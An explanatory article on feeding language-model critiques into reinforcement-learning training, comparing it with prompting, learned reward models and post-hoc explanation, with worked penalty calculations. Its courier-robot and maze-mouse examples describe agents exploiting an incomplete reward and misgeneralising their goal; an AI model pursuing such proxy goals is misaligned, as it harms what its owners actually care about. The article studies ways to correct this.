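# Using a Language Model Critic to Penalise an Agent During Reinforcement Learning

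## What is a language model critic in the training loop, and how does it differ from an explanation given afterwards?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a road simulator or a conversation. It receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. This works well when someone can define a reward that captures what they want, which is often the hard part. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, list reward design among the field's longstanding problems, because most hand-designed rewards are suboptimal or lead to unintended behaviour.

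A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can fill part of that gap by taking a record of what the agent did and writing down what was wrong with it. An LLM critic is a language model that judges an agent's behaviour in words, a score, or both. If the judgement feeds into training and so changes what the agent learns, it is an in-loop critique. A post-hoc explanation could have exactly the same wording, but the model writes it for the agent's owners after training has finished, and it does not change the agent.

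### A courier robot and the basic terms

Suppose a courier robot has to carry a parcel across a garden. It earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 for every step. The short route takes 5 steps and crosses a flower bed, while the long route takes 8 steps and goes round it. The robot can also stay put, which scores 0. The owner wants the flowers to survive, but the reward contains no term for flowers.

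The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt at the task (papers also call an attempt an episode, a trajectory or a rollout). Many definitions of the return multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. For tasks of known, finite length, γ can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum, as it is for the courier.

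A return means little on its own. The advantage of an attempt is how much better it did than a baseline, such as the average return of several attempts. If an untrained robot tries each of its three options once, the average return is 7/3, or about 2.33.

| What the robot does | Steps | Return | Advantage over the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the flower bed | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | +2.67 |
| Goes round it | 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | −0.33 |
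| Stays put | 0 | 0 | −2.33 |

Training repeats a loop of three stages: act, score, update. The robot makes some attempts with its current policy, each attempt gets a score, and the learning algorithm changes the parameters so that the actions with good scores become more likely. Then the robot tries again with the changed policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online book on training language models, puts the update into one line. With the advantage as the score, it reads:

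$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to action a_t in situation s_t. The term with ∇ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The size of the advantage A_t sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction, which makes the action less likely.

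The first update makes the courier robot more likely to cross the flower bed and slightly less likely to go round, although both routes deliver the parcel. As the robot crosses more often, the average return rises towards 5 and the advantage of the long route falls towards −3. The algorithm is working correctly, but maximising the reward it has kills the flowers.

Language models go through the same loop. In *EVPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The only reward comes at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe this kind of signal as "a single bit of information per rollout". Every token in the answer has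 the same return, so if an answer of several thousand tokens goes wrong at one step, the reward doesn't show which one. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

A critic can be useful for two separate reasons. The reward may leave out something the owner cares about, as the courier's does. Or it may capture the goal but carry too little information for the agent to learn quickly, as can happen with the reward for a maths answer.

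### The other meaning of "critic"

The word "critic" already had a technical meaning in reinforcement learning before language models, and it still causes confusion. In actor–critic algorithms, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value function, which is a learned estimate of the future return from a given situation. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the value function for language models as a function that takes a prompt and an unfinished answer and outputs a single number, the expected future reward. The value function has to keep training alongside the policy because the expected return changes as the policy does. A reward model, which scores finished answers, normally stays fixed during this training.

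The estimate serves as a baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm, subtracts the value function's estimate from the actual return to get the advantage, as *EVPO* sets out. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the value function and compares several attempts at the same task with their average, much as in the courier's table. This can confuse readers, because a paper may say that GRPO has no critic, meaning no value function, even when an LLM critic supplies the rewards in the same training run.

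In the courier example, when the robot is two steps into the short route, at the edge of the flower bed, it has three steps left before the delivery, so the remaining return is 10 − 3 = 7. Two steps into the long route, it is 10 − 6 = 4. A well-trained value function would output roughly those two numbers. Both forecasts are correct, but they don't discourage the robot from driving over the flowers, and a more accurate value function may even help it settle on the short route sooner. An LLM critic instructed to look for damage could write that the robot drove over the flower bed on steps 3 and 4. It can therefore apply a standard that is missing from the predefined reward, which is all the value function predicts.

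The critic may not do this, though, since much depends on what it has to go on. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains agents with a critic model, includes the instructions for that model. They tell it to base its feedback strictly on the official scoring, point out only issues and directions for improvement, and give no praise. That is sensible where the official score is trustworthy. But a courier's critic under the same instructions would not object to the flower bed, and might well criticise the long route for wasting three steps.

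The form of the judgement also varies. CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), takes a question and an answer and writes a critique that quotes passages from the answer and comments on possible problems. The safety critic in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) monitors a language model's output during training, names the type of violation, such as toxicity or harmful advice, and marks the text where it occurs. The training program then computes a reward from this information. The critic's developers tested it on 100 prompt–response pairs that they had built by hand, and 97.6% to 98.0% of its judgements were correct, depending on the wording of the critic's prompt. The wording made little difference in this test, but 100 constructed cases is a small test for a critic that will judge a model's outputs throughout training.

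*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also distinguishes generative reward models from critic models. Generative reward models write a critique and give a score, but the critique is mostly a by-product of the scoring. The purpose of a critic model is to write the critique. Both are LLM critics in the broad sense, but which kind an experiment used matters, because a critique written only to produce a score may contain little that a learner could act on.

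At least one design merges the old and new meanings of "critic" by forecasting, as a value function does, but in prose. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, argue that a single number compresses many different kinds of failure and gives a language model little guidance on how to improve. In their method, a language model learns to predict, in short written summaries, what will happen after an action and what reward will follow. It then reads several of these predictions and writes an assessment of the action with reasons. Because the forecasts concern the task's own reward, such a critic trained on the courier's returns would presumably learn to explain why the route through the flower bed is better, unless its prompt also mentioned plants.

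### Criticism that changes the agent and explanation that does not

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers on explaining trained agents to people, and distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An intrinsic explanation comes from a policy that people can read as it stands, such as a set of rules. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a policy that may be quite opaque. One common post-hoc technique is to train a simpler model, often a decision tree, to imitate the opaque policy, so that people can read that model instead.

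A post-hoc explanation of the courier's behaviour might be that the robot crosses the flower bed because this saves three steps. This is true, and the owner may be glad to know it, but the explanation does not change the robot's parameters, so the robot will cross the flower bed again. If the explanation prompts the owner to rewrite the reward and train a new robot, any change in behaviour comes from training on the new reward.

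An in-loop critic makes its remark about the flower bed while the robot is still learning, and the training program turns the remark into a deduction from the reward for that attempt. This lowers the advantage of crossing. If the deduction is large enough, crossing has a lower return than going round, and the update that used to strengthen trampling now weakens it. Whether the robot stops trampling depends on the size of the deduction, how reliably the critic detects trampling, and whether the robot ever tries the long route.

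A method that produces explanations during training is not necessarily an in-loop critic. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) describes a middle group of methods whose explanations let a user step in when the agent, like the courier, is maximising its return but failing on some other criterion. These explanations affect the policy only if the user acts on them. An in-loop LLM critic influences the policy automatically, attempt after attempt, without anyone needing to read what it writes. Its mistakes are therefore more serious than those in an explanation, because they train the robot to do the wrong thing rather than just misinforming its owner.

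The other borderline case is advice given to an agent while it works. *Caddie*, the method in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), trains a critic to give written feedback to a language model agent partway through a task. The agent uses this feedback to choose its next action, so the criticism does alter its behaviour, but training changes only the critic's parameters, not the agent's. A courier that is warned of "flowers ahead" on every trip will go around them, but will go straight across again once the warnings stop.

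Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) organise their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, around this difference. They sort methods by when language takes effect and what it modifies. Language can define the task before anything runs, improve a single attempt without changing the model, or alter the model's weights during training and so affect everything the model does afterwards. They consider the key distinction to be whether the effect persists. In-loop critique belongs with the methods that alter the weights, and Caddie's advice with those that improve a single attempt.

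### A number or a text

Criticism can enter training in two forms, one of which is a number. *CriticSearch* (2025) trains language models to answer questions with a search engine. A frozen LLM receives the complete attempt and the correct answer, then marks every action Good or Bad, and the training program converts these marks into rewards for the individual turns. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) leaves the task reward unchanged and adds a separate training term, weighted by λ, that shifts probability from the steps criticised to the steps approved. Both methods reduce the critique to a sign and a size before updating the policy.

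The other form is the text itself, which the learner reads. Song and colleagues place it between a bare score and a full demonstration of the right answer. A sentence can identify where the error is, which rule the answer broke, or how to repair it, and it takes less work to produce than a worked solution. "You drove over the tulips on steps 3 and 4; go round by the gate" gives the learner much more information than a deduction of a few points. But the text is usually available only during training. When Song and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to conversations of attempt, feedback and second attempt, the second attempts improved because the model had learned to use feedback, but the first attempts, made without feedback, barely improved. They needed additional training objectives to carry the benefit over to the first attempt.

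A numerical penalty can train any kind of policy, including a small network that takes in camera images and puts out wheel speeds. That network cannot take a sentence as input, so a courier built this way can receive criticism only as a penalty. Learning from the text requires a learner that can read, which in practice means a language model, so Song and colleagues ran their experiments on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Good results on those tasks are not evidence that criticism helps a robot or a driving agent, and a penalty that works in a driving simulator does not show that the critic's words contributed. The benefit of text is unsettled even for language models. Tayal and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the approach, write that it is still unclear when verbal feedback speeds up learning or improves the resulting policy.

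## What are the four ways to use a language model in reinforcement learning?

The courier robot's owner could use a good language model in four ways to try to save the flowers. In policy prompting, the model drives the robot itself, following written instructions to choose each action. To build a learned reward model, the owner has the language model compare recorded trips, then trains a separate scorer on those comparisons. With in-loop critique, the language model criticises each trip while the robot trains. With post-hoc explanation, it describes the robot to the owner after training.

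| Route | What goes into the language model | What comes out | When it runs | Do the agent's parameters change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy prompting | Instructions, the current observation, sometimes notes on earlier attempts | The next action | At every decision, for as long as the agent works | No |
| Learned reward model | Pairs of recorded attempts and a description of the goal | A preference within each pair | On a sample of attempts, before or during training | Yes, through a scorer trained on the preferences |
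| In-loop critique | One attempt, often with its result | Words, marks or a score for that attempt | Throughout training | Yes |
| Post-hoc explanation | Records of the finished policy, or a simpler copy of it | A description for people | After training | No |

Cao and colleagues divide the field differently, sorting methods by whether the language model acts as an information processor, reward designer, decision-maker or generator. Their "reward designer" category seems to include both preference labelling and criticism. Tayal and colleagues also group those two together, but they add a useful scale, which runs from giving the learner the full text of a critique to reducing a comparison to a single number. The two routes that change the agent's parameters differ mainly in how much of the language model's judgement reaches the agent.

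### Policy prompting and remembered reflections

In policy prompting, the language model is the agent. Its prompt contains instructions (such as "deliver the parcel, stay off the flower beds") and a description of the sensor readings, and the model outputs an action. The owner can change the agent's behaviour by editing the instructions, and doesn't need a reward function.

Instructions only cover what their writer thought of, so some systems let the model add to its own prompt after a failure. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system that gave verbal reinforcement learning its name. An actor, a prompted language model, attempted the task. An evaluator then scored the attempt using a fixed rule, a set of tests or another call to a language model. If the attempt failed, a third component read the record and the score and wrote a short note on what went wrong and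 what to do instead. The note went into the actor's prompt, and the actor tried the same task again. The prompt usually kept only the last one to three notes because context space was scarce.

One example comes from AlfWorld, a collection of household tasks played in text. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found a mug, but went to the wrong desk and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. It then wrote a note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. On the second attempt it did so and finished in three actions.

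*Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) writes the resulting policy as

$$\pi\left(a_t \mid I,\; c_{t-1},\; o_t,\; rx^{\{1:e-1\}}\right)$$

where I is the instruction, c the record of the current attempt so far, o the latest observation, and rx the notes from all earlier attempts. Everything that changes between attempts stands to the right of the bar, as input. The model's parameters are the same on the tenth attempt as on the first, so deleting the notes brings back exactly the agent that failed the first time. The notes are also quite local. "The lamp is on desk 1" is no help in a room that keeps its lamp on a shelf. A lesson from prompting outlives the prompt only if someone later trains on the transcripts, and at that point the method has become a different one.

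Within those limits, the gains were large for their time. Using GPT-3, the agent with reflections solved 130 of 134 AlfWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. The comparison agent could also retry tasks, but without notes, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds. These counts are cumulative over repeated attempts at the same tasks, so they measure how well an agent can retry a task using memory more than they measure general skill.

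The programming experiments show more clearly what the written reflection contributes. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% unaided. It still solved 60% with its own tests but no reflection, 52% with reflection but no tests, and 68% with both. Reflection helped when tests, which are more reliable than the model's opinion, had first shown that the code was broken. Without tests, the agent kept trying to fix programs that already worked.

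The same weakness explains why Reflexion scored lower than GPT-4 alone on MBPP, a set of short Python problems (77.1% against 80.1%). On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong. On the similar HumanEval set, the figure was 1.4%, and Reflexion raised the score from 80% to 91%.

Two other tests showed no real benefit. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its notes were unhelpful. With a weak open model, starchat-beta, the HumanEval score was 26% both with and without reflection. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these scores are out of date, but the design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses it with the same limit of three notes, discarding the oldest first. *MUSE* relaxes the limit by summarising old notes, and also records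 what went right.

Policy prompting is attractive for the courier if a language model can steer it fast enough, but it isn't an option if a small network runs the courier.

### From preference labels to a learned reward model

The second route keeps the small network and uses the language model to build its reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2017 in which people compared short clips of agents in Atari games and simulated robotics, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the procedure as a cycle of collecting comparisons of the agent's recent behaviour, fitting the reward model to them, and training the policy on the fitted reward. The cycle then repeats with new comparisons, because the agent now behaves differently.

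A language model can replace the people in the first step. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), the model receives two stretches of recorded traffic and a verbal instruction listing the objectives. It assesses each stretch separately on every objective and on the balance between objectives, then outputs 1 or 2 to indicate the better stretch, or 0 if it isn't confident. The training program discards the pairs marked 0.

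Label quality depends on the model and on what the comparison requires. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) tested several open Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on choosing the better of two walks through a small grid. They did poorly, mainly because they could not count how often each walk visited the goal square, although the comparison was otherwise trivial. GPT-4.1 labelled 100 out of 100 pairs correctly with the same prompt. In the published example, it counted the visits by running a few lines of Python.

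The fitting step turns these choices into numbers. Let R̂ be the reward model, which gives a score to each move from one situation to the next, and add up its scores over an attempt ω. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts two totals into the probability that a judge prefers the first attempt:

$$\hat P(\omega_1 \succ \omega_2) = \frac{\exp \sum_{\omega_1}\hat R}{\exp \sum_{\omega_1}\hat R + \exp \sum_{\omega_2}\hat R}$$

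Training then adjusts R̂ to minimise the pairwise preference loss over all labelled pairs:

$$L(\hat R) = -\sum_{(\omega_1,\omega_2,\mu)} \Big[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\omega_1 \succ \omega_2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\omega_2 \succ \omega_1)\Big]$$

The label μ is (1, 0) if the judge preferred the first attempt, (0, 1) if it preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

Suppose an early version of the reward model gives 2 to the courier's trip across the flower bed and 1 to the trip round it. The predicted probability that a judge chooses the trip round the bed is then e¹/(e¹ + e²), about 0.27. If the language model did choose that trip, the pair adds −log 0.27, or 1.31, to the loss. If training then changes the scores to 1 for crossing and 3 for going round, the probability rises to 0.88 and the pair's loss falls to 0.13.

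The loss depends only on the difference between the two totals, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. The scores therefore have no natural relation to the courier's 10 points for a delivery, and combining the two rewards requires choosing a weight. The label also covers the whole trip and doesn't identify steps 3 and 4, so the reward model has to learn from many pairs that the worse trips all involve driving on flowers. It can't learn this from the pairs if every recorded trip crosses the bed.

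Once the reward model is fitted, training can continue without the language model. The reward model is often a small network that scores millions of steps with little compute, and its output has the same form as any other reward.

### A language model that reviewed a policy halfway through training

An early study on this route comes close to in-loop critique. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) wanted to correct an agent that had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Their agent was a mouse in a maze game that earned 10 points for reaching the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in an upper-right region of the maze. In the test it could be anywhere, but a mouse trained this way tends to run to the upper right corner regardless. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent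 but pursues something that only coincided with the goal during training.

The researchers trained the mouse with PPO for two-thirds of a budget of 75 million steps, then paused to give GPT-4 Turbo 300 recorded attempts and ask it for ways the training might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries it pointed out that cheese and location were impossible to tell apart. On its suggestion, they built mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 of the same mouse's attempts in them. From these they made about 1,800 pairs, matched for maze size, and GPT-4 gave a preference for each. It chose the attempt shown second 56% of the time and the first 43%, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

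The preferences trained a small image network with the loss above, in an hour on one graphics card. The mouse then finished its training in the original mazes, with the cheese still at the upper right, on the reward

$$R' = \lambda \hat R + (1-\lambda) R$$

where R is the game's reward and R̂ the learned one. (λ is a mixing share here, and the full method sets it to 1, which drops the game's reward altogether.)

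The researchers varied the size of the region that held the cheese during training. For seven sizes (2 to 7, and 9), the corrected mouse scored higher in the test mazes than a mouse trained throughout on the game's reward, and for three others the two were level. The corrected mouse still earned the maximum in the training mazes. The gain was largest at size 4 and absent at size 1, where the cheese is always in the corner and no reward can favour running to the cheese over running to the corner. With large regions, the mouse trained on the game's reward learned to find the cheese anyway. For regions smaller than 4, an equal mix of the game's reward and the learned penalties (λ = 0.5) did no better than the game's reward alone, because the penalties were too rare and mild to outweigh it.

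Nait El Barj and Sautory emphasise that GPT-4 could supervise a task it could not do. It solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all needing three moves or fewer, but correctly judged whether a given path reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases. That is modestly better than guessing, which would score about 50% because half of the paths reached it. Measured against GPT-4's judgements, including the mistaken ones, the reward model was cautious. When it clearly favoured one attempt, GPT-4 had nearly always done the same (95% to 97%), but the reward model reproduced only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences.

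The result is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-4's preferences and how much from the new mazes. The reward model learned from mazes with the cheese in varied places, while the comparison mouse's training included nothing from such mazes. A simple program that preferred whichever attempt reached the cheese might have produced the same improvement. Of GPT-4's output, only its preferences were used in the mouse's training. Its written diagnosis, the part most like a criticism, went to the researchers, who built new mazes in response.

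### Reward models that write and language models that code

Some reward models write a critique before they give a score. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) observe in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* that an ordinary reward model has to score an answer in one pass, without reasoning first. They keep a language model's text output and add a second output that produces a number. The model reads a question and an answer, writes a critique, then computes the score from all three.

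The model first learns to imitate critiques written by a much larger model. It then writes its own critiques for the whole dataset and learns to score from them, using the preference loss plus a weighted term that preserves its ability to write critiques. Training it to score from the larger model's critiques instead lowered the results considerably, because in use it scores from its own.

On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, the critiques improved average accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 for a 70-billion one. The practical benefit was smaller, as the win rate against a stronger model's answers rose by 1.84 and 0.89 points respectively when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. Picking among answers doesn't train an agent, so this is only indirect evidence that a reward model improved by critiques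 would train a better one.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a larger teacher model. Its method, Critic-RM, samples ten critiques of each answer from the model itself, each with a mark from 1 to 10, and keeps a pair of answers only if the average marks agree with the human preference. The model then summarises or ranks the remaining critiques, and training shifts gradually from writing critiques to scoring answers. RewardBench accuracy rose from 86.4% to 89.6% or 90.5%, depending on the variant. The paper reports this as a relative improvement of 3.7%–4.7%, which is 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points. The critique-out-loud method, retrained on the same preference pairs, reached 87.6%, which suggests that filtering out bad critiques helps. Critic-RM makes the reward model slower, since it has to write critiques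 before every score.

*MM-RLHF* (2025) applies a similar two-part design to models that handle images. Short human comments were poor training material for the critiques, so the researchers had to expand them into fuller reasons first. Other designs require almost no writing from the model. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes some that ask a language model whether an answer is correct and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward.

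A language model can also write the reward as a program. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and asked for a reward function in Python. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates, and the system trained a policy on each one that ran without errors. The system then returned the best candidate to GPT-4 with a text summary of how each term in the reward had changed during training, and GPT-4 revised the code. This process ran for five rounds. The final rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 robot tasks, even though the training settings had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards.

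Eureka includes written criticism during training, but the criticism is of the reward function. Eureka also chooses among candidate reward functions using a measure of success that someone must supply. If the courier's measure counted only deliveries, a reward function with a term protecting flowers would gain no advantage from that term, and might well lose to one without it.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds human feedback to a similar process. Its generated reward code roughly matched or beat expert code on 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks. After each training cycle, a person can watch a video of the robot and comment, for instance that it should open a cabinet by the handle, and the language model rewrites the reward code accordingly. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100%, although the gain was smaller when the first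 version of the code was poor. The method needs a description of the environment in code. *DrS* (2024), which instead learns rewards from signals of success, describes *Text2Reward*'s access to source code as a main difference between the two methods.

Tayal and colleagues classify such mixed methods by the main function of language in them, and group reward code with the methods that define a task. A narrower rule is more useful for comparing agents during training. It classifies each method by what the policy's update receives and where that input came from.

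- If no update takes place, the method is policy prompting when the language model chooses the actions and post-hoc explanation when it describes them. Reflexion is policy prompting, although it writes a criticism after every failure.
- If the update receives a number from a scorer fitted to preferences, the method is a learned reward model, whatever the scorer wrote on its way to the number. Critic-RM and the critique-out-loud models belong here. So do Eureka and Text2Reward, by extension, because their reward is also built first and applied to attempts afterwards.
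- If the update receives a language model's own verdict on that attempt, or the text itself, the method is in-loop critique.

By this rule, "LLM-as-Judge" in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is in-loop critique when a prompted model scores each attempt directly, with no reward model fitted in between. The same model can also fall into a different category when it is used differently. For example, using Critic-RM's critiques to deduct points at the criticised steps during training would be in-loop critique.

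### The four routes for the courier

The costs below are relative, and being able to read a text does not guarantee that it describes what the robot learned.

| Route | Learning signal | What the owner can read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy prompting | None reaches the parameters. "Stay off the flowers" works while it stands in the prompt. | The instructions, the notes from failed trips, and any reasoning the model writes before it acts | No training, but a call to the language model for every step of every delivery |
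| Learned reward model | A score for each step, from a scorer that has learned to favour trips that spare the flowers | Usually only which trip of each pair the language model preferred. Reward code is readable as a rule, and some scorers write critiques. | A batch of comparisons, then cheap scoring. New comparisons when the robot starts to behave in ways the old ones did not cover. |
| In-loop critique | A deduction for the trip, or for steps 3 and 4 in particular. A robot that can read could also learn from the sentence. | A remark on each trip the critic reviewed, if it writes one | Calls to the language model throughout training, none once the robot is at work |
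| Post-hoc explanation | None. The robot goes on crossing the flower bed. | An account of why the finished robot takes the short route | A few calls after training, plus a new training run if the owner wants different behaviour |

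## How does a written criticism become a penalty on the right step?

The update that trains the courier robot uses one number for each step. A program must therefore turn a criticism such as "you drove over the tulips at step 3" into a penalty and assign it to a step. If the program assigns the penalty to the wrong step, even a true criticism can train the wrong habit. The effect on training depends on what the critic sees, the form of its report, and where the program puts the number in the learning calculation.

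### From a recorded trip to a number

At a minimum, the critic is given a single action. At step 3 that action is "forward", which looks the same on gravel and on tulips. A description of the garden before and after the step (tulips upright, then flat) reveals the damage. A record of the whole trip also shows later consequences, such as soil from the bed on the doorstep. The critic also needs the owner's written rules, because the recording doesn't show whether these flowers matter to anyone.

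Giving the critic extra information can make a large difference. In *CriticSearch*, the critic sees the correct answer before it marks the searches. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave exactly the right answer to 38.4% of questions, averaged over four test sets, compared with 36.6% when the critic did not see the correct answer and 35.3% with no critic. So more than half of the critic's benefit came from having the answer in its prompt. The only comparable information the courier's critic has is the owner's rules.

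Long attempts cause a different problem, because the critic may have to find the relevant moment among hundreds of turns. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) give their critic one successful attempt in full and only short previews of the failed attempts at the same task. The critic can then search the failed attempts and read the passages it selects.

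The courier's critic has to return the fault, the step and the severity, such as "drove over tulips", step 3, severity 2 on a scale from 1 to 3. The training program then has to find these values in the report. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, Dong and colleagues, 2025) states the required format in the critic's prompt, extracts the numbers with a regular expression (a search for a fixed text pattern), and then normalises them. The program also needs a rule for reports it cannot read. Treating them as "no fault found" is the cautious choice, but it hides the failures unless someone counts them.

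A threshold can then discard trivial complaints, such as a brushed leaf, before the penalty weight λ sets the scale. If the program ignores faults of severity 1, the penalty at step t is

$$p_t = \begin{cases}\lambda \cdot \dfrac{\text{severity}_t}{3} & \text{if severity}_t \ge 2\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With λ = 6, the courier's penalty is 6 × 2/3 = 4.

Many methods don't have the critic rate the severity of an error. CriticSearch's critic answers only Good or Bad. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* uses +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means that the critic abstains. It argues that the direction of a criticism is often easy to obtain, while a calibrated reward for every step is hard to obtain. The drawback is that minor and serious errors count the same.

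### Where the penalty goes

Suppose that the flower bed is narrow, so that only step 3 touches it, and that the two routes share their first two steps, so the robot chooses between them at the edge of the bed. The program can subtract the 4 points from the reward for step 3, or wait and subtract them at the end of the trip. In this table, "return" means the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards.

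| Step | Reward, no penalty | Return | Reward, 4 charged at step 3 | Return | Reward, 4 charged at the end | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 (flowers) | −1 | 7 | −5 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 8 | −1 | 8 | −1 | 4 |
| 5 (delivery) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The whole trip is worth 1 point under both schemes. But steps 4 and 5 have returns of 8 and 9 if the program applies the penalty at step 3, and only 4 and 5 if it applies the penalty at the end. These two steps do no damage, because the flowers are already flat by step 4, and the best thing the robot can do then is finish the delivery. The lower returns may teach it to hesitate on the far side of the bed instead. A learning algorithm could learn over many trips that these steps are harmless, but it would need more data.

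A penalty in the reward also lowers the returns of all earlier steps, here steps 1 and 2. This is sometimes right, because an early step can commit the robot to a bad route. To confine the penalty to one decision, the program can instead subtract it from the action value, which is the estimated return from taking a given action in a given situation. At the edge of the bed, driving on has an action value of 7 and turning aside has 4. A penalty of 4 lowers the value of driving on to 3, so the robot turns aside. The estimates for other steps don't change as long as the program subtracts the penalty when the robot chooses and doesn't save the result to the stored estimates.

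The program can also apply the number to the advantage, which the update uses directly. Suppose the robot makes four attempts, two by each route, and the program compares each return with the group's average, as in GRPO.

| | Crosses | Crosses | Goes round | Goes round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return without penalty | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Advantage | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | |
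| Return with penalty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Advantage | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | |

The penalty reverses the signs, so the update now strengthens the detour. Any penalty of less than 3 would have left crossing ahead.

However, this comparison loses the critic's information about which step was wrong, because it adds up each attempt's rewards before comparing them. All five steps of a crossing get −0.5, whichever step the program penalised by 4 points. This does no harm for steps 1 and 2, because both routes begin with them and the pushes of −0.5 and +0.5 cancel out. Steps 4 and 5 of the crossing aren't on the long route, so nothing cancels their −0.5. The usual form of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns both the 1.5 and the 0.5 into 1. In a group with only two different returns, a penalty of 40 would therefore have the same effect as a penalty of 4.

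A critic that can identify the faulty step is therefore of limited use in plain GRPO. The methods below all keep the information about which step was faulty.

### Rewards on individual words

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) put the critic's verdict into the reward token by token in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*. The models they used are now mostly of historical interest, but their method, RELC, directly tested the placement of the critic's verdict.

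One of their examples is a sentence about a film that praises the visuals and then complains about the story. The task is to write positive text, and an automatic classifier gives the sentence −2. The critic quotes the passages that it finds positive or negative. The program finds them in the text, gives +1 to each of the two tokens of praise and −1 to each of the three tokens of complaint, and puts the classifier's −2 on the last token. The total reward for token t is

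$$r_t = \alpha_1\, r^{\text{task}}_t + \alpha_2\, r^{\text{critic}}_t$$

with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.2 in this task. The complaint therefore costs 0.6 and the praise earns 0.4. The amounts depend on how many tokens the critic quotes, so a wordy fault costs more than a terse one, whatever its severity.

The main experiments trained GPT-2 large, a small model even then, with GPT-3.5 as the critic. The baseline was PPO under the same team's settings, without the critic's rewards.

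| Task | Measure | PPO alone | PPO with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a negative opening positively | Share of positive continuations | 54.1% | 59.1% |
| Avoid toxic text | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Summarise Reddit posts | Preference score from a reward model | 3.25 | 3.88 |

The summary score needs careful interpretation because it comes from the same reward model used in training. Word overlap with the reference summaries fell slightly, but five human raters, who each judged 200 samples, gave RELC's summaries higher marks, especially for factual accuracy. RELC also worked without a stronger critic. When Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters served as both policy and critic, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 12.5% to 3.7%.

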